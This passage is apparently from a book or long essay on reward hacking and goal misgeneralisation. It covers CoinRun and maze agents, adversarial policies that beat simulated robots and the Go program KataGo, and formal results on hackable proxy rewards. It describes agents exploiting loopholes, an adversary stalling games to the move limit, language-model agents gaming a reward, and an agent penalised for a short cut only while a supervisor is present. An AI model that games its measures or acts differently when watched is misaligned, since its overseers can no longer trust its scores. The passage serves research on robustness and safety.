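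An experiment with keys and chests was less clear-cut. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

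This looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. But a corner of the screen also shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent mistook these for keys in the maze and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. An agent can therefore both pursue the wrong goal and fail through lack of skill in the same game.

In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Calling this an error would be unfair, because the training never established whether colour or shape mattered, and a person might have made either choice.

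### How much variation an agent needs

The same complaint applies to CoinRun. Like the lamp and the exit, the coin and the end of the level always go together in training, and moving right is probably easier to learn than finding coins. The test then requires the agent to treat the coin and the end of the level as different goals, which it had no chance to learn in training.

Langosco and colleagues therefore trained other agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem, and moving it more often reduced it further. The incentive behind this change was tiny. Suppose an agent that ignores coins still hits 55% of the misplaced ones by accident, as the baseline agent did. If 2% of training levels have a misplaced coin, ignoring it costs

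0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

or about 0.9% of the available reward. When the coin never moves, the cost is exactly zero.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level during training. The agent learned to go for coins all over the level, including places where it had never seen one. The rule it learned extended well beyond its training conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning can only produce brittle tricks.

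The problem was harder to fix in the maze with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner and made that region larger in successive experiments. The agents got better at finding randomly placed cheese as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because location had become an unreliable guide well before then.

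Training also has to vary the right things. The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 different levels and learned to handle new arrangements of enemies and obstacles. But it learned nothing about the coin from this variety, because the coin's position never changed. Engineers who randomise their robot simulators face a similar problem.

*CoinRun* tried to avoid this by letting an agent continue learning in the test levels without information about rewards there. The agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. It had practised in the altered levels, so this is different from coping with a change on first sight. The method would be useful to someone who can collect experience in new conditions but can't easily score it.

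The success of varied training weakens the claim that neural networks can't learn the intended task, but it is much less reassuring to someone who has to trust a particular trained agent. A designer who knows that an agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level can move the coin in some training levels. But nobody thought to vary the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, because nobody knew that agents were using it.

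### What people already know

The human players in the HackAtari study had a large advantage over the agents. A person playing Pong has already handled balls, knows that one object can block another, and expects the ball to matter more than the opponent. Most CoinRun players will know that they are supposed to collect coins. The agents started with randomly initialized networks and had to learn all this from pixels and points.

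A fairer comparison might use a person who knows nothing about coins and has completed thousands of levels that all ended at a wall. That person might also run past a misplaced coin. The paper's title calls the agents "not even close to Human Intelligence", which goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment compares learners with very different histories. People may be more robust because they learn in better ways, or mostly because they have already learned more.

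This objection changes only the explanation for the agents' failures. An agent trained on Freeway may still be unable to cross a road with stationary cars, which a person can do, and anyone who wants to use such an agent has to deal with that. The objection is stronger against the broader conclusion that any deep learning system would fail in the same way, since a network could in principle acquire similar knowledge before it starts on a particular game.

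Giving a network part of this knowledge, the locations of objects, reduced its losses, but the Pong agents still weren't told which object to follow. The Schema Network's designers built in more, including a way to represent causes and plan with them. Its average with the raised paddle was far higher than that of the A3C agent with extra object information, so knowing what causes what seems to matter more than having a list of objects. However, the two systems also differed in how they learned and chose their moves.

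General-purpose models are a more important case now, because they learn about many games from text and images before they play any particular one. All the agents in these experiments learned a single game from scratch, so their results don't show how a general-purpose model would cope with a lazy opponent in Pong or a misplaced coin. To find out, researchers would need to measure the model's score on the standard game before changing it. A low score on an unfamiliar game could reflect a lack of skill rather than fragility.

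## Opponents trained to find a player's weaknesses

Researchers who alter a game by hand can test only the weaknesses they think of. In a two-player game, they can instead train a second agent to find weaknesses. They freeze a trained agent, the victim, so that it stops learning, and reward the second agent, the adversary, only for beating it. If the adversary wins by provoking the victim's mistakes, without playing well in general, researchers call its policy an adversarial policy.

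Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player game. If *s* is the current situation and *a* is the adversary's move, then

what happens next = rules of the game (*s*, *a*, victim's move in *s*)

The victim's moves follow a fixed rule, so they are part of the adversary's environment. The kind of search that finds bugs in simulators can therefore also find faults in the victim's policy.

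### Losing to an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained to play games between simulated robots. In one game, one humanoid robot tries to reach a finish line while another tries to block it. In others, the robots wrestle, or one takes a penalty kick against the other. The victims had learned by self-play, competing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and had no access to the victim's network.

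The trained blocker fell to the ground, lay in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner fell over even though the blocker never touched it. The trained blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker, which stands in the way, won 47%.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed value, so that it could no longer see the blocker. The runner then won 99% of games against the same adversary. Against the normal blocker it did worse, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. Evidently the runner could still reach the line, and seeing the adversary had disrupted it. In Pong, hiding the opponent had the reverse effect, because the agents relied on the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

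Blockers and wrestlers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, though such opponents won 30% to 50% in the penalty game. Most of the victims could therefore cope with strange behaviour in general, and failed only against opponents trained to beat them.

The attack worked less well against some wrestlers. A wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of falling. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged adversary controls fewer of the numbers that the victim sees, though a four-legged body is also harder to tip over.

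Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. When the extra training included no other opponent, the runner lost its ability to handle a normal blocker, but training against a mixture of opponents preserved most of its skill. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries won by physical obstruction, lying where the runner would trip over them.

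These simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. Some of the same researchers then used the board game Go to test a highly skilled victim.

### Passing too early

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of stones they have on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones surround.

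In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The program can play directly from these suggestions or first search through possible continuations, and each "visit" adds one position to the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

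The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random parameters. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo scored nothing for the empty points in the area where it was stronger, because the adversary's scattered stones bordered them too.

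A human player might well have passed in the same position. People finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and removing those stones before counting. By that convention KataGo had won easily, so some critics suggested that it was only playing as people do and that the researchers had beaten it on a technicality.

Wang and colleagues reply that they used computer rules that KataGo had trained on. These rules remove a dead stone only if an algorithm can establish that the area around it is completely safe. KataGo's network receives the rules as input, and its developer estimated that between a few per cent and 20% of its training games used essentially these rules. The researchers had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass like a person.

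The network's own estimates support their reply. In a sample of 250 games, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move and predicted an average margin of about 134 points, but it won only three games. A person who knew the scoring rules would have used a few more moves to capture the scattered stones.

But this weakness was shallow. The trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, probably because a search that tries passing reaches the end of the game and counts the real score. The researchers also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, and the adversary then lost every game.

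### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. The new adversary found a strategy that has nothing to do with scoring rules:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

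In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began its encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring of stones as late as move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often only one move before.

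The original KataGo, without the rule about passing, was just as vulnerable. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row is based on 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at the low end, it would win most games against a program that would need over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

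More search did help KataGo. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. But the adversary later trained against versions of KataGo that searched more, and it learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose the wrong move with a billion.

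David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information round the ring of stones without detecting when the information returns to a stone it has already covered. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

The researchers tested whether the ring was responsible by changing the colour of one stone, a test similar to moving the lamp in the maze. The change broke the ring but didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

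### Beaten by beginners

The adversary that beat KataGo plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both black and white. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage there because its search assumed that opponents would reply as KataGo would. Even against KataGo, it sometimes set up the ring, had a chance to capture it and played elsewhere.

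The results therefore form a circle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. If novices could not beat the adversary, its success might only have meant that the researchers had found a way to train a strong player with less compute.

Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network instead of their own.

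People transferred the strategy much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot that strangers had set up on the Go server. Pelrine also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would virtually never lose. Others have used the ring to beat several more programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

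The weakness therefore lies in a general type of position, which a person can describe, recognise and set up from many starting points. The adversary had not just stumbled on an exact sequence of moves that KataGo happened to answer badly.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Over the next few months, the original adversary went from winning 97% of games at 4,096 visits to winning none of 400 against a newer network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

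In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after KataGo had received much more of the same training. They also tested two defences of their own. The table shows some of the successful attacks. Its last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the victim.

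| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's share of computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | Small ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | Ring with many loose stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
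| Vision transformer | Ring in the centre | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which was new, exploits the rule against recreating an earlier board position. KataGo makes an unnecessary move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it because that would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo falls for this even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

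While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues had to close a loophole in their set-up. Games ended after 900 moves, and the program scored whatever was on the board then. The adversary learned to drag out many of its games to the limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall while it was temporarily ahead, so they began counting these games as losses. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and it fell to zero when they made the penalty for stalling larger than the penalty for the heaviest normal defeat.

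The gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits per move. Another adversary, which built rings, won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary won 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary against the May network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

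Their own first defence was to repeat this exchange for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and then trained the adversary against the improved network. Each new network quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against, at least when it used 256 search visits per move. It also remained strong against the adversaries from earlier rounds.

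After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used another ring, with a small diamond of stones inside. A person would see all these rings as variations on one idea. The remedy is always to capture the stones inside before the adversary closes in. The network had apparently learned to deal with particular rings instead of learning this general remedy.

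The nine rounds made the network much harder for new adversaries to beat at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without exposing them to the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, where the original KataGo had lost 97% of its games. The defended network was somewhat weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any person.

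The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. If this made it hard to recognise a large ring, a vision transformer might do better, since it can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that with heavy search it plays at about the level of the best humans.

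The transformer still lost to rings of stones. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an 11-by-11 position with a ring in which Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the transformer's estimate for White dropped to a roughly correct 1.7%.

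For this attack, the retraining alone used about 73% as much computing power as the transformer's training, a large share because that training was short. The experiment is therefore good evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness, but weaker evidence about how a transformer trained as much as KataGo would do. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would resist such attacks.

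Combining convolutional and transformer blocks may make a network harder to exploit. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that alternating the two reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues say the test used ring positions from the original attack. Training a new adversary against the combined network would be a more demanding test, because KataGo's retrained networks also did well against existing attacks but lost to newly trained adversaries.

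### Average play and the worst case

A program's average win rate depends on which opponents it meets:

average win rate = sum over opponents of (share of games against that opponent × win rate against that opponent)

worst-case win rate = lowest win rate against any opponent

Suppose a program plays one game against each of 10,000 opponents. It has a 99.9% chance of beating each of the 9,999 ordinary ones and a 2.7% chance of beating the last, who knows about rings. Its average is

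(9,999 × 0.999 + 0.027) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 99.89%

Without the last opponent, the program's win rate would have been 99.90%, a hundredth of a percentage point higher. No normal test would detect a difference that small, even though the program almost always loses to that opponent.

Self-play rarely exposes such a weakness. In theory, idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo played about 57 million training games against versions of itself that seldom build rings, so it had little training in handling rings. Enthusiasts and professionals used the program for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

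For most of that time, the weakness hardly mattered. It became important when someone went looking for it. People can learn the method, so any opponent who has read about it can now cause the failure deliberately. How much a system's poor worst-case performance matters depends largely on whether anyone has a reason to cause it.

Training an adversary can show only that a player's worst case is at least as bad as the result the adversary gets, since a better attack may exist even when one fails. The original ring adversary made little progress for a long stretch of training, then abruptly became effective against KataGo with search, so researchers could easily have stopped too early and declared KataGo safe.

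Finding attacks is also slow. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more varied attacks, found with less computing power, might eventually give a network enough examples to learn the general idea. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one approach that needs less computing power, called MADRID, which searches directly for game settings in which an agent does badly instead of training an opponent.

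Tseng and colleagues also propose that a program should never reach a point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended networks meets this standard, because an amateur could save the ring almost every time. The failures also fit the definition of fragility used for the altered video games, because replacing a strong opponent with this adversary makes Go easier for a person, yet KataGo goes from winning to losing.

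However, people have never faced the same kind of test. The ring adversary trained on about a million games against opponents that did not learn from their defeats. Nobody can play a million games against one person, and a person who lost a ring would probably watch for rings in the next game. People might also have strange weaknesses that such a search would uncover. The Go experiments establish that KataGo has a weakness that beginners lack, but not that human players have no comparable weaknesses.

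The experiments also leave the cause uncertain. All the programs that lost to rings appear to have learned in much the same way, by playing against themselves and using search to improve their networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared weakness comes either from this kind of training or from deep learning more generally. To find out which, researchers would need to train a new adversary against a strong Go network that had learned differently, for example by playing a varied population of opponents.

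## Why optimisation finds loopholes, and whether ability makes it worse

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning find similar exploits, so a general explanation should apply to any search for a high score, whether or not it uses a neural network. Mathematicians who study reinforcement learning have supplied part of that explanation.

### When a score can mislead

A policy's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Chance affects most games, so researchers use the average over many episodes, called the expected return:

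J(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Every policy has two such averages. J_proxy uses the reward the designers wrote, and J_true uses a reward that would capture the intended task exactly. If designers could write down that exact reward, they would train on it, so J_true is mainly a theoretical tool.

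Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A)

Switching from A to B then raises the score but makes the result worse. An exploitable world model is defined the same way, with the model's predictions in place of the proxy.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, which all matter equally to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the reward is hackable relative to what the owner wants.

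The main theorem is that almost every proxy reward is hackable if the agent can follow any policy, including policies that act partly at random. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same return.

A coin toss shows why the condition is so strict. Put both returns on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and suppose the two rewards agree on which policies those are. A third policy gets 0.6 by the proxy and 0.4 by the true reward. Now let a fair coin choose between the best and worst policies at the start of each episode. This mixture gets 0.5 by both rewards, so switching from the mixture to the third policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The only way to rule out such reversals is for both rewards to give every policy the same position on the scale. (Policies that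 can't remember the toss need a longer proof.)

The theorem assumes a finite number of positions and moves, and rewards that depend only on the current position and move. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well by the proxy, but limiting the choice to a finite list of policies can avoid it, as with the robot's eight possible choices of rooms.

Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition covers reversals of any size, including harmless ones and those between policies that no training run would ever reach. For example, a dishwashing agent that solved climate change would get a low proxy return and a high true one, but there is no need to worry that training might produce such an agent.

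### A race and a loop

Suppose that finishing a boat race pays 100 points and ends the episode, while a loop near the start, like the one in CoastRunners, pays 15 points every 10 steps. Over an episode of 1,000 steps,

racing = 100

looping = (1,000 ÷ 10) × 15 = 1,500

Six laps of the loop earn 90 points and seven earn 105, so looping earns more than the 100 points from racing once the time limit reaches 70 steps. If the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, switching from racing to looping raises J_proxy from 100 to 1,500 and lowers J_true from 1 to 0.

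The policy that scores highest on the proxy loops first and then finishes the race. If the race takes 60 steps, an agent can loop 94 times, then race, and collect 1,410 + 100 = 1,510 points. Racing scores slightly more per step than looping, about 1.67 points against 1.5, so looping is attractive only because finishing ends the episode. If the boat could start a new race straight away, 16 races would earn 1,600 points in 960 steps.

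Other changes to the rules have less obvious effects.

| Rules | Race at once | Loop throughout | Loop, then race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above, 1,000 steps | 100 | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| Prize raised to 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,410 |
| Time limit of 60 steps | 100 | 90 | No time |
| 1 point charged per step | 40 | 500 | 510 |
| 2 points charged per step | −20 | −500 | −490 |

Raising the prize ensures that a good optimiser finishes the race, but only after 94 laps of the loop. A time penalty removes the loophole only if it exceeds 1.5 points per step, because each lap then loses more points than it gains. Discounting favours looping here, since the prize is 60 steps away and the loop gives points after ten. With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, looping forever is worth about 140 points and going straight to the finish about 55.

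### Extra rewards that cancel out

In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned an extra shaping reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting that reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced such faults to the form of the added reward and worked out which form is safe.

The designers first give every position *s* a value Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

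γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With γ equal to 1, moving forward earns exactly as much as moving back costs. Over a whole episode the extra rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_end − Φ_last) = Φ_end − Φ₀

because everything in between cancels. If the designers set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ₀ for every policy, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. The cancellation works with discounting too. In the boat race, a potential that gave the boat 15 points on the way out of the loop would take 15 points away on the way back, and 100 laps would earn nothing.

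*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designers know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

But the guarantee concerns only the best policy, which training may not find. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much such rewards help learning depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. Adding a potential also can't fix a bad reward. If the 15 points belong to the game's own score, as OpenAI says of the targets in CoastRunners, looping remains as attractive as before.

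### How a little more skill can change everything

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one would end up closer to what the designers wanted. The race with a penalty of 1 point per step shows how this could happen. An expert who hits every target earns 15 points per lap and loses 10 to the penalty, so each lap adds 5 points. A beginner who hits a third of the targets earns only 5 and loses the same 10, so the beginner does best to race at once.

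As the beginner's aim improves, the best policy stays the same until a lap earns 10 points. Just above that threshold, the best policy is to loop for 940 steps before racing. The best available score rises smoothly through the threshold, but the finishing time jumps from step 60 to step 1,000.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such jumps in four simulations. Their agents controlled self-driving cars among human drivers, set COVID-19 restrictions, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks and trained networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. To vary ability in other ways, they changed the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

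The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden. The clearest case involved cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. To see why this pays, imagine 20 cars on the motorway doing 30 metres per second and one waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25, the average is 25. If the last car never joins, the average is

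(20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21 ≈ 28.6

and one journey never ends.

Some of the other falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of what the true reward is. In the diabetes simulation, Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, so a larger network that reduced the risk by giving more insulin scored worse on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used a simulation of the same disease with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised money. In the COVID-19 case, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but lost true reward because early restrictions are unpopular.

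Greater ability didn't always hurt. In Riverraid, the researchers used a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better and scored more, but some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything. With another Riverraid proxy, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial period in which both rewards rose.

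The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often this happens. But the traffic result is hard to explain as weakness, because the larger networks found a policy that the smaller ones missed, and it scored better on the measure they were trained to raise.

### The same fall without a neural network

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used no neural networks in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small environments at random, along with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and used an exact planning method to find policies. As they made the method pursue the proxy more strongly, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, counting falls of any size.

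The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that nearly every imperfect proxy allows a reversal somewhere, but in about four fifths of these cases the optimiser did not follow the rise-and-fall pattern. That percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, and real designers don't choose rewards at random. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports hacking in 21.3% of 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, which is close to the one fifth of cases that did follow the pattern, but the similarity is probably a coincidence.

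Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true return geometrically. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it makes each move in each position. Expected return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both returns. Eventually the optimiser reaches the edge of what any policy can do and has to move along it. This still raises the proxy return but may lower the true one. Stopping early enough avoids the fall, and the researchers derive a rule for when to stop.

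### More parameters, same loop

A newer experiment tested larger networks on a board game version of the boat race. The track has eight cells, four of which carry arrows. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the rewards as 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the clockwise direction and a charge of 1 point per step. The intended task is to complete laps, but a boat can also step onto an arrow, step back and repeat:

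full lap = (4 × 3 − 8) ÷ 8 steps = 0.5 per step

back and forth = (3 − 2) ÷ 2 steps = 0.5 per step

The game gives the same reward for going back and forth as for completing laps. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the game, in episodes of 50 steps. Models of every size settled into going back and forth. The two largest scored about 22 points each, while a hidden measure of progress round the track ended near zero. A much larger model with no training on the game completed laps, scoring 24 points and 48 on the hidden measure.

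Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure to explore, because the trained models never tried a full lap. But a model that did try one would have gained almost no extra reward, so training didn't favour laps, and adding parameters couldn't change that. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) gradually changed a trained network's parameters while keeping its return about the same, and found a reward-hacking strategy in one game from the same family. This is another sign that scores can fail to distinguish reward hacking from intended play.

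In another of these games, the agent is penalised for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want it to avoid the short cut at all times. The larger models did better on both the game's score and the hidden measure of the intended task. With 7 billion parameters, two of three training runs reached a score of about 25 and a hidden measure of about 10. With 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25, although the researchers ended those runs early to save money. The gap between the two measures stayed at about 15 points.

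Studies of other language models have also had mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps in stronger coding models, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased gaming.

These results are compatible if greater ability lets training reach more policies. The best available proxy return then cannot fall, but the true return of the policy that achieves it can rise or fall. Which happens depends on whether the newly reachable policy is a loophole, like the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, or the intended solution, like the working crafting table in Minecraft.

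### Keeping the agent on familiar ground

Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition of hackability too strict to be useful, because nearly every proxy counts as hackable under it. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy does.

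Average speed passes this test on a motorway full of human drivers, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the designers have no reason to notice that the relation doesn't hold when cars do this. Training then teaches the cars to stop there. The designers' score fails outside its usual conditions, while the policy does what it learned to do.

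The remedy is to penalise the agent for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy:

adjusted return = J_proxy(π) − λ × distance from the situations and moves of the base policy

The table shows the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better. The last column is for agents trained on the true reward, which designers normally don't have.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
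| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four cases, the penalty turned very bad results into an improvement. But in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the gain from training on the true reward, perhaps because good policies there are unlike the base policy. The figures also use the λ that gave the best true return. Someone without the true reward couldn't choose λ that way, though the method worked reasonably well over a range of values.

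Later proposals, including *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), use the same kinds of simulation. Success there might not carry over to loopholes nobody has identified yet.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* is another, smaller study, which penalises a known loophole directly. A simulated robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can carry each patch to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor can't distinguish between the two. A network trained only on the sensor's score delivered nothing to the bin and scored 23 out of 24.

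The study then charged the agent for covering dirt, and for still holding dirt at the end. Every patch that leaves the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, so

gain in sensor score = patches delivered + patches hidden or still held

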